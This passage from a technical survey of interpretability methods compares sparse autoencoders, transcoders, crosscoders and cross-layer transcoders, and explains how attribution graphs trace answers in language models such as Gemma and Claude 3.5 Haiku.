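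The drawback is that S x is not made of features. S is a full matrix, which would have about 590,000 weights for each layer of GPT-2 small, and it acts on every token. Circuit tracing can still pass through it. If an earlier feature has activation z₁ and decoder vector d₁, and a later feature has encoder vector e′, the contribution through the linear path is z₁ (e′ · S d₁), and the part in brackets is the same for every text. A researcher can therefore see that a signal went through the path and measure its strength afterward, but has no list of activating passages to explain why the layer transforms the signal that way. Interpretability scores cover only the sparse features, so they wouldn't fall directly if S produced more of the layer's output. Paulo and colleagues leave the interpretation of the linear path to future work.

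Lower reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that a model's behaviour is better preserved. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons in the MLP layers of Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear map to correct the output. The corrected neurons had a much higher reconstruction error than transcoders, but they kept the predictions closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because the linear map was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and transcoders usually aren't. Quirke and colleagues found that further training on the KL divergence can improve transcoders too.

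### A language model with known units

Nobody knows which units an ordinary model computes with, so neither readability nor behaviour shows whether a dictionary has found them. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model whose units are known. It has five layers and a 256-dimensional residual stream, and it learned from short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK rule lets only eight activate on a token, so the layer's output is always a sum of eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

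The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. They scored 0.866 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.605 for the neurons of an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Guessing would score 0.5. One neuron responds to loud noises and another to characters learning a lesson.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active on each token, the same as the layer's neurons. For each neuron, they found the decoder vector closest in direction to the vector the neuron writes. They then averaged the cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. They repeated the comparison under other sparsity rules, including Matryoshka training, which nests smaller dictionaries inside a larger one.

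| Sparsity rule | Active features | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK | 8 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK | 16 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK | 8 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka | 8 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The values are averages over three training runs, whose results hardly differed. With TopK and eight active features, the transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's reconstruction error.

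Korznikov and colleagues say the gap arises because an SAE can reconstruct the outputs with any set of directions that fits their geometry, including directions that no neuron writes. A transcoder must also predict from the input which features should be active, which rules out many of these solutions. The SAE failed even though the outputs here have exactly the form that SAEs assume and the correct dictionary was one of its possible solutions.

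The transcoder may have done better because it has the same form as the layer it imitates. The other rows of the table partly address this, since the transcoder kept its lead when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's. But its features were still thresholded readings of the same input, and it still had exactly as many features as the layer had neurons. An ordinary MLP layer may pack many concepts into fewer neurons. Korznikov and colleagues made such a layer by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron drew mainly on about 150 of the original neurons. Training a transcoder on this compressed layer and checking whether it recovers the original 8,192 units would be a closer test of how transcoders do on ordinary MLP layers.

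The transcoder's recovery was also far from complete. A cosine similarity of 0.709 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and the best matches among 8,192 random directions would average about 0.24. The transcoder explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the layer's output, even though its features were often far from the true directions.

### The same output from a different computation

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, argues that researchers moved from SAEs to transcoders without noticing how much stronger their claims had become. An SAE's features describe what the activations contain, while a transcoder's features also describe how the layer computes its output. That second description can be wrong even when every output is right, just as different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list by different steps. The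 difference can matter on unusual inputs, where two methods that gave the same outputs during training may give different ones.

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. Two ReLU neurons can do this for one number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random inputs learned features that match these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, p, recur in 5 per cent of the training data. It has a 1 in each of its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder then learned a feature that activates on p and outputs p, although the layer treats p like any other input.

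The sparsity penalty favours memorising p because that takes only one active feature, rather than one for each of the three positions. In Olah's experiments, the extent of memorisation depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, for the first three positions only, that the new feature writes (1, 1, 1) × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p the ReLU gives 1 and the output is (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ rises to 1.1, the layer's output becomes (1.1, 1, 1), but the feature writes (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The transcoder wrongly makes the second output depend on the first input.

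The table of all such dependencies is called the Jacobian. It lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the layer's own Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the feature's has ones in all nine places. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

extra loss = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing both matrices for a large model would take a lot of computation. Instead, one can pick a random direction during training, calculate how each output would change if the input moved that way, and penalise the difference. On average this gives the same penalty, up to a constant. In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three positions remained slightly off.

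Olah asks readers to treat all this with low confidence and names two problems with the remedy. First, a transcoder could match the Jacobian artificially, using features with large weights and very negative offsets, which affect the Jacobian strongly while barely activating. Second, a perfect match may not be desirable, because if a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small effects from those other features that a good explanation should leave out.

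An ordinary transcoder can also differ only so much from the model, because it has to match the model again after every MLP layer. Cross-layer transcoders are less constrained, since one feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model in which they replace a computation with several steps with a sum of single steps.

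In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on the input and output of a component so that the Jacobian between the two sets of features is also sparse, meaning each output feature depends on few input features. This method keeps the original component in place, unlike a transcoder, which replaces it and may compute the output differently.

### Faithfulness in real transcoders

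*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* applied the Jacobian test to transcoders for real models. It measured the match by flattening the two Jacobians into vectors and taking their cosine similarity, which was about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of the match came from the features that nearly copy single neurons. Those features scored about 0.3 on their own, while the rest scored only about 0.05.

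Olah's argument implies that even a good transcoder should score below 1, so 0.3 is hard to judge by itself. The low score of the remaining features is more informative, because a feature that the layer actually computes with several neurons should still be detectable in the Jacobian, and as a group these features barely are.

They are also less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and counted the features that appeared in both. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were near-copies of neurons. With a million features, about 22,000 recurred, so making the dictionary about 30 times wider only roughly doubled the number of stable features. In transcoders trained with TopK, the features that did not match neurons often stayed close to their random starting directions. In one trained with JumpReLU, most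 of the features that ever activated had moved well away from their starting directions, so how far features move depends on the training method.

In the Sparse Transformer test, matching neurons counted as success because the neurons were the readable units the transcoder was meant to find. In an ordinary model, researchers could have studied the neurons directly, although a transcoder that matches them has still found something the model uses. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, removing the contributions of the features that match a known set of arithmetic neurons cut accuracy on addition from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent.

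The evidence from one case study is more favorable to transcoders. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features at the same place combine two to four neurons, and some of these features respond only to red. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" in this combined form. Their Jacobian test can't determine this because it covers only small changes to the input, not the effect of larger interventions.

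## What does a crosscoder find across a model's layers?

An SAE or a transcoder covers one layer, but some features may span several. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced the crosscoder in a preliminary note, had two reasons to expect such features.

One reason is that several layers may compute a feature together. Every MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring MLP layers work almost like two halves of one wider layer, except that the later one also receives the earlier one's output. A model with more layers than a computation has steps could easily split one step between two layers. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. A dictionary trained on only one of those layers would find only part of the feature.

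The other reason is that once a layer has added a vector to the residual stream, the vector stays there until a later component cancels it, as Shi and colleagues point out. SAEs for consecutive layers therefore learn the same feature repeatedly. In a hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, two features are present at five consecutive layers, and MLP layers combine them into a third feature, present at the last three. Per-layer SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, and most of the connections between them would lead from a feature to its own copy in the next layer. An ideal crosscoder would need three features and two connections.

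The duplication also occurs in practice. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of sparse dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) tried to initialize multi-layer dictionaries by joining features from single-layer SAEs. They kept picking features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. To avoid this, they worked upward from the earliest layer and excluded the later features most similar to those already chosen.

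### Encoder, decoder and loss

A crosscoder takes the activations h₁, h₂ and so on from several layers at the same token. It computes a single set of feature activations from all of them and uses that set to reconstruct every layer:

z = ReLU(E₁ h₁ + E₂ h₂ + … + b)

ĥₗ = Dₗ z + cₗ for each layer l

Each feature therefore has one activation per token, but a separate encoder vector and decoder vector for every layer. Training minimises

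loss = ‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + … + λ (z₁ n₁ + z₂ n₂ + …)

Here nᵢ is the sum of the norms, or lengths, of feature i's decoder vectors across all layers. Researchers can't fix these norms at one, as they usually do for an SAE, because the norms show how strongly a feature is present at each layer. The factor nᵢ keeps the crosscoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors.

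Suppose a crosscoder covers two layers with two dimensions each, and one of its features has decoder vectors (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 1) at layer 2. The feature's encoder vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), and its offset is zero. If h₁ = (2, 0) and h₂ = (0, 2), each layer contributes 1, so the feature's activation is 2. Both reconstructions are exact, and the penalty is λ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4λ.

Two separate SAEs would each need a feature with activation 2 and decoder norm 1, and their penalties would also add up to 4λ. Merging the two features leaves the penalty unchanged but frees a place in the dictionary for another feature.

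### Why the penalty adds up the norms

It might seem more natural to join a feature's decoder vectors into one long vector and multiply the activation by its length. This joint norm is the square root of the sum of the squared norms, and it treats features that spread over layers differently from the sum of the norms.

| Decoder norms at two layers | Sum of norms | Joint norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
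| 1.41 and 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The joint norm penalizes a feature equally whether it occupies one layer or two, while the sum penalizes it more for occupying two. With the sum, a feature therefore spreads to a second layer only if that improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the added penalty. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the sum partly because it brings out features specific to one layer, or to one model when a crosscoder compares models.

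They also wanted to compare the crosscoder's loss with the total loss of separate SAEs. In the example above, the joint norm would cut the penalty from 4λ to 2.83λ when the two SAE features merge, although neither layer gets a better description. A crosscoder could then get a lower loss than the SAEs just by spreading its features across layers. The joint norm does give a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of active features across the whole model, but Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments.

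### Acausal and causal versions

A model computes its layers in order, but in the basic crosscoder, a later layer can help activate a feature that reconstructs an earlier one. Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal and describe two others that follow the model's order.

| Version | What each feature reads | What each feature writes |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the layers the crosscoder covers | All of those layers |
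| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and later ones |
| Strictly causal | One layer | Only activations that the model computes afterwards |

The difference affects how researchers intervene on features. An acausal crosscoder feature's activation depends on the last layer too, so to ablate the feature at an early layer, a researcher has to run the whole model once to compute the activation and then again with the change. With a weakly causal feature, the researcher can compute the activation as soon as the model reaches the feature's input layer.

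The cross-layer transcoder is a strictly causal crosscoder, since an MLP layer's output comes after its input. This kind of crosscoder can't capture what attention does, so researchers who use it to trace circuits have to handle attention separately.

### Eighteen layers in one dictionary

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally in the loss. For each training compute budget, they searched for the best number of features and training steps.

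A crosscoder feature needs an encoder vector and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers. Training a crosscoder with 18,000 features therefore takes as much compute per step as training 18 SAEs with 18,000 features each, or 324,000 in all. Training 18 SAEs with 18,000 features in total would take an eighteenth of that compute.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a substantially lower loss than the SAEs. The sum-of-norms penalty doesn't reward a feature for spreading across layers, so this is good evidence that the layers share a lot of structure that separate SAEs have to learn repeatedly. But finding that structure takes compute, and at large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

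Lindsey and colleagues counted the features active anywhere in the model on a token. By this count, the crosscoder needed far fewer features than the SAEs for the same total reconstruction error. A feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. This slightly favors the crosscoder, because each of its features has 18 decoder vectors, which can all point in different directions. A researcher saves effort only if one description of the feature fits every layer.

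In principle, a researcher could get the same saving by training SAEs and then grouping features that activate together. Lindsey and colleagues expect this to be difficult, partly because different SAE training runs produce different features.

They also tried to get the benefit with less compute by restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. A window of one layer gives ordinary SAEs, and a window of all 18 gives the full crosscoder. The loss improved fairly evenly as the window grew, so no narrow window gave most of the benefit. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same compute.

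A weakly causal crosscoder was slightly more compute-efficient than the acausal one and slightly less efficient than the SAEs. It needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform equally well, perhaps because a feature that can read only one layer receives less information.

Those compute figures come from a simple implementation that also multiplies out the decoder vectors of inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues thought that skipping these might let weakly causal crosscoders use less compute than SAEs, since most of a crosscoder's compute is in the decoder. McDougall and colleagues used a method of this kind, which made the compute for their multi-layer dictionaries grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square, although the number of weights still grew with the square. They trained weakly causal crosscoders for five Gemma 3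 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each covering four layers between about 25 and 85 per cent of the way through the model.

### Features that fade and turn

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features from the 18-layer crosscoder to see whether features belong to one layer or many. Most features had their largest norm at one layer, and the norm fell off on both sides of it. The drop was abrupt for some features but often gradual, and many features had a substantial norm at most or all layers.

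Lindsey and colleagues also compared the directions of each feature's decoder vectors at different layers. The directions were much more alike than expected by chance, but they changed considerably, even between layers where the norm stayed large. Some features kept a fairly stable direction for as long as they lasted, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. The researchers call this change in direction feature drift, and they conclude that the residual stream isn't simply carrying these features forward unchanged.

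Drift affects what it means for a feature to be "the same" at two layers. Yun and colleagues had earlier trained one dictionary for all the layers of a model, with a single fixed direction for each feature, so a feature was the same at two layers if it had the same direction. In a crosscoder, a feature is the same if it activates on the same tokens, even if its direction changes. The feature in the two-layer example turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so Yun and colleagues' method would need two features to represent it.

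Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, also used one SAE with fixed directions for every layer. They expected features to become active at some layer and stay active at later layers, but on a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer. Drift could explain this, because a fixed direction stops matching a concept once the concept's direction changes. But the result would look the same if the model used the concept at only one layer.

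A feature's gradual growth over several layers is consistent with cross-layer superposition but doesn't prove it. Suppose a feature's decoder norm is 1 at one layer and 2 at the next. The two layers may each have computed half of the feature from the same inputs. Or the earlier layer may have computed all of it, and the later one may have detected it in the residual stream and added another copy. Lindsey and colleagues point out that researchers can't distinguish these cases from the norms and would need to analyse the circuit.

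### Before and after an MLP layer

A crosscoder can also show what a single MLP layer adds. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on the residual stream before an MLP layer and on that layer's output. Its encoder takes only that residual stream as input, but its decoder reconstructs both, whereas a transcoder would reconstruct only the output.

The features formed three clear clusters when compared by the norms of their two decoder vectors. Some were present only before the layer, some only in its output, and the rest in both. The layer newly computes the features found only in its output.

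Because every encoder vector reads the stream before the layer, a researcher can find a new feature's inputs the same way as for a transcoder. In one case, the new feature activated on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its inputs activated on one such word in a specific context. Lindsey and colleagues often saw new features that were more abstract than their inputs, although they hadn't studied this systematically.

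Features in the shared cluster may explain drift. Lindsey and colleagues took those with 30 to 70 per cent of their total decoder norm on the output side and compared each feature's decoder directions on the input and output sides. The correlation between the two directions was weakly positive on average but varied widely between features. The MLP layer seems to pass on many features with their content unchanged but write them in a different direction. Each time this happens, the feature's overall direction in the residual stream shifts.

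### Do the features depend on many layers?

A large decoder norm at a layer shows that a feature helps to reconstruct that layer. It doesn't show that the layer helps to activate the feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two separately with a score they call coherence:

coherence = sum of a quantity over the layers / its largest value at any one layer

Norm coherence uses the feature's decoder norm at each layer. Functional coherence uses the average relative change in the feature's activation when the researcher sets one layer's activations to zero at the crosscoder's input. With eight layers, either score ranges from 1, when only one layer contributes, to 8, when all layers contribute equally.

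In the two-layer example, both decoder norms are 1, so norm coherence is 2. Setting either layer to zero halves the activation, so functional coherence is also (0.5 + 0.5) / 0.5 = 2. If the encoder vectors are instead (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0, 0) at layer 2, the activation and both reconstructions stay the same on this input. But the feature now depends entirely on layer 1, so its functional coherence is 1.

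Demou and colleagues trained acausal crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B. In their plots for Pythia-410M, the features had an average norm coherence above 7, which made them appear to span all eight layers. Their average functional coherence was only about 2, meaning they drew on about two layers.

They propose two changes. The first builds all the encoder and decoder vectors from a smaller set of shared components, which ties together a feature's vectors at different layers. The second, masking, sets each layer to zero with a probability of 5 per cent during training, while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. Functional coherence stayed at about 2 with shared components alone, and doubled when masking was added.

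They also tested how well single features identify a text's topic, language or sentiment. The table gives F1 scores averaged over six such tasks. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that belong to the class with the share of texts in the class that the feature flags. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared components | Shared components and masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
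| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did worse than SAEs on three of the four models. Its reconstruction was worse on all four, with about twice the squared error on Gemma-2-2B. The 18-layer result seems to be the opposite, possibly because Lindsey and colleagues held the total number of features constant. Demou and colleagues trained the SAEs with the same settings as the crosscoders. If those settings included the number of features, each SAE had as many features for one layer as the crosscoder had for eight.

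Demou and colleagues attribute the standard crosscoder's weakness to its dependence on so few layers, but their table makes this doubtful. On Pythia-410M, the version with shared components but no masking had a functional coherence of only about 2, yet it scored higher than the masked version, whose features depend on about twice as many layers. The shared components seem to account for the better scores. The rise in functional coherence from masking is less impressive than it looks, because masking trains the crosscoder on the same disturbance that the measure uses.

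A feature with low functional coherence can still be present in other layers. Every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder reads a single layer by design, so its functional coherence is 1 no matter how many layers it persists through. The measure is more relevant to cross-layer superposition. If several layers each supplied a separate part of a feature, the crosscoder would probably need to read more than two of them to detect it.

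The high norm coherence may come partly from the training method. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK, which, in the form they give, doesn't penalize large decoder norms at extra layers. Lindsey and colleagues used a penalty that does, and their features mostly peaked at one layer. Their crosscoder also covered a whole model, while Demou and colleagues used eight layers from the middle of one, which are likely to resemble each other more.

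Some evidence suggests that features that depend on more layers are more meaningful. In the masked crosscoder for Gemma-2-2B, features with high functional coherence activated on US states and cities, verbs of advocacy, or words for supernatural beings. Those with low coherence activated on digits, closing brackets and fragments of words. A language model judge found 3,319 features with a shared meaning in this crosscoder, compared with 405 in the standard one. Demou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge did not always reliably distinguish a shared meaning from a shared grammatical role. They trained each version only once per model and didn't report the judge's counts for shared components without masking.

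### From activations to computation

A crosscoder can describe all the layers compactly, but that description doesn't establish how the model computes each layer from the one before. Suppose a crosscoder feature reads from layer 1 and writes to all later layers, and its contribution at layer 10 activates another feature there. A researcher can connect the two features directly, skipping the layers in between. This makes the circuit much shorter, but the model may have amplified or rewritten the first feature several times in those layers. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a crosscoder's causal account probably differs from the model's actual computation.

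*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tests how much of a model's computation an acausal crosscoder explains. The test builds on the idea that someone who understands a model should be able to prove that it performs well without running it on every example. Such a proof would go through the model layer by layer. At each step, it would start from the crosscoder's reconstruction of one layer, work out what the next layer would do to it, and compare the result with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the next layer. Errors from each step would carry over into later ones.

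The researchers treat features one at a time to keep the proof short. This causes errors when several features affect the same neuron, because two features can together activate a neuron that neither could activate alone. A list of features and decoder vectors doesn't show this interaction.

The researchers trained their main crosscoder on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. On average, each neuron's most influential feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total size of its inputs from features. When they kept only that feature at each neuron in the second layer, the model retained 10 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction preserved. The errors were too large for the method to prove anything useful about the whole model, though it gave informative bounds for single MLP layers.

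Some of this interaction is avoidable. An extra penalty on all but the strongest feature at each neuron raised that feature's share from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. At one penalty setting, the strongest features alone retained 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance in the second layer. A stronger penalty did more harm, and at one setting the full reconstruction preserved only half as much performance as before.

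*Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that, even with every feature in place, the loss recovered by the reconstruction fell from an average of more than 90 per cent in the first layer to 13 per cent in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, twice the width of the residual stream, to cover 17 sites in the model, so a larger one might preserve more.

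## How do cross-layer transcoders trace a model's answer?

An acausal crosscoder reads all its layers at once, so its features do not show which layer computed what. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this because each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a method that uses CLTs to explain a model's answer to a single prompt. They trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

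### One encoder vector, many decoder vectors

If xₗ is the input of the MLP layer at layer l, the CLT computes

zₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D(1→l) z₁ + D(2→l) z₂ + … + D(l→l) zₗ

The vector zₗ holds the activations of the features that read layer l, and ŷₗ is the prediction of that layer's MLP output, yₗ. The matrix D(1→l) holds the decoder vectors with which layer 1's features write to layer l, and so on. Training minimises

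loss = ‖y₁ − ŷ₁‖² + ‖y₂ − ŷ₂‖² + … + λ (tanh(c n₁ z₁) + tanh(c n₂ z₂) + …)

In the penalty, the subscripts index individual features, and c is a constant. Tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small, and it levels off at 1 as the input grows. If a feature's c n z is 3, doubling its activation raises its penalty only from 0.995λ to almost exactly λ. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features and does little to shrink strong activations.

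The factor n is the joint norm of a CLT feature's decoder vectors, whereas the crosscoder loss uses the sum of the decoder norms. With the joint norm, writing to further layers adds little to the feature's penalty.

The largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model had 10 million features. An average token activated 88 of them, and the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on an average token and an error of about 21.7 per cent. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because they have so many decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma-2-2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and that training one with five million features for Gemma-2-9B would take about 3,844 hours.

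### Why the paths get shorter

In many models, the residual stream vector grows longer from layer to layer. Each component rescales the stream before reading it, so an early contribution makes up a smaller and smaller share of what later components read unless later layers add to it again. Several MLP layers in a row may therefore write much the same information, which Ameisen and colleagues call amplification. Per-layer transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, need a new feature at each of those layers.

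Suppose the MLP layers 1, 2 and 3 each add (1, 0) to the residual stream on the token "Copenhagen", and a feature for Denmark at layer 4 has encoder vector (1, 0). With per-layer transcoders, a researcher has to follow a chain of three Copenhagen features, each helping to activate the next. One CLT feature at layer 1 can write (1, 0) to all three layers. If its activation is 1, it contributes 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to the Denmark feature in a single step. The fixed connection strength between two CLT features is the dot product of the later feature's encoder vector with the sum of the vectors the earlier feature writes before the later feature's layer.

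Ameisen and colleagues found such a chain on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven containing only Copenhagen features, while the CLT's Copenhagen features were all in layer 1. For one prompt of this kind, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. A long chain is also fragile, because one missing feature cuts off everything before it.

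### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest tokens and the original's mistakes. Errors build up across layers because, after the first replacement, the features read a residual stream that already contains errors.

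A copy that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any one answer. For each prompt they want to study, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Replace the MLP outputs with the CLT's predictions.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors of layer normalisation at their values from the original run.
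4. At every layer and token, add the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's prediction as a constant.

The local replacement model now has exactly the same output as the original. Step 4 guarantees this match for any dictionary, so it isn't evidence for the features. Even a CLT with no active features would match, because the constants would contain the whole computation. The match therefore doesn't show how much of the answer depends on features and how much on constants.

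### From a million edges to a readable graph

Once steps 3 and 4 have fixed everything else, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features at each token, the constants from step 4 (called error nodes) and the most likely next tokens. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times the strength of its connection to the target node on this prompt, including routes through attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops at them.

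Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's weight and scale the weights into each node so that they sum to 1. They multiply these scaled weights along every path from a node to the answer and add the products to get the node's influence. By default they keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the remaining graph. This leaves roughly a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

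They chose these thresholds by hand, and the size of the graph depends heavily on them. On one prompt, different settings left between 27 and 236 nodes. Because the pruning uses absolute values, contributions of 5 and −5 both count as strong influences, even though they cancel in the model.

The last step is to group features that play the same role in a given prompt. For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three of its features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three features connect to the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

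### From Dallas to Austin

To complete "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first identify the state, which the prompt doesn't name, and then recall its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied this prompt with attribution graphs and found features for Texas linking Dallas to Austin. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features, and also found a group of Texas features. When Oakland replaced Dallas in the prompt, the graph contained a group of California features.

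The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, Hanna and colleagues ran the original model on the Dallas prompt, multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values. Their published probabilities are for a slightly different wording of the prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

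| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | outside the top five | 0.303 |
| San | outside the top five | 0.112 |

The results fit a two-step computation. Changing the state changed the capital to match. The most likely answer was Sacramento and not a more famous Californian city, so the part of the prompt that asks for a capital probably still affected the answer.

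The size of the intervention weakens this evidence somewhat. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to use negative multiples. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so setting the features to zero leaves the rest working. This is plausible, but activations so far from their normal values could also have effects that never occur in ordinary use.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so intervening on it takes care. If a researcher added each decoder vector while the model ran, the change at layer 2 would alter the output of layer 3's MLP, and the feature's decoder vector for layer 3 would then be added to that output, counting the effect twice. To avoid this, the researcher calculates the altered MLP outputs beforehand, holds them fixed over a range of layers (Hanna and colleagues used 16 to 21), and lets the model compute normally from there on.

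With this procedure, a direct edge between two features will almost certainly pass the test, because the edge weight and the intervention use the same encoder and decoder vectors. The test is more informative about downstream effects, such as the model's answer changing from Austin to Sacramento.

Ameisen and colleagues got a less clear-cut result from Haiku's answer to "36+59=". In the graph, one path works out the last digit, using a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, while other paths estimate the size of the sum. When they reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was 8, as it would be for 9 + 9. Reversing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The separate paths seem to be real, but the graph does not predict exactly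 what happens when one of them is disrupted.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. Both use the scaled weights from the pruning step. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the definitions in full:

- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that starts at the prompt's tokens and not at error nodes.
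- The completeness score takes, for each node, the share of its direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the answer.

If every node in a chain receives 0.8 of its input from the node before it and 0.2 from an error node, the chain's completeness score is 0.8, however long it is. The replacement score drops as the chain gets longer, from 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with two steps to 0.41 with four.

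On one example prompt, taken from a patent text, the two kinds of transcoder differed in just this way.

| 10 million features in the 18-layer model | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The nodes in the two graphs are about equally well explained, and shorter paths could account for most of the gap in the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores over their whole test set more than any other change to the method. The higher score is justified if a CLT's short paths fairly summarize what the model does. But a CLT that skipped steps the model takes would also score higher, so the replacement score can't show whether a CLT is skipping steps.

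Ameisen and colleagues therefore also compared graphs with interventions on a larger scale. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature, one at a time, and measured how much later features changed. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

A stricter test made the same change in both the local replacement model and the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over more layers, the responses matched much less well, especially in size. Claims about features a few layers apart are therefore safer than claims about chains that span many layers.

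### Open tools

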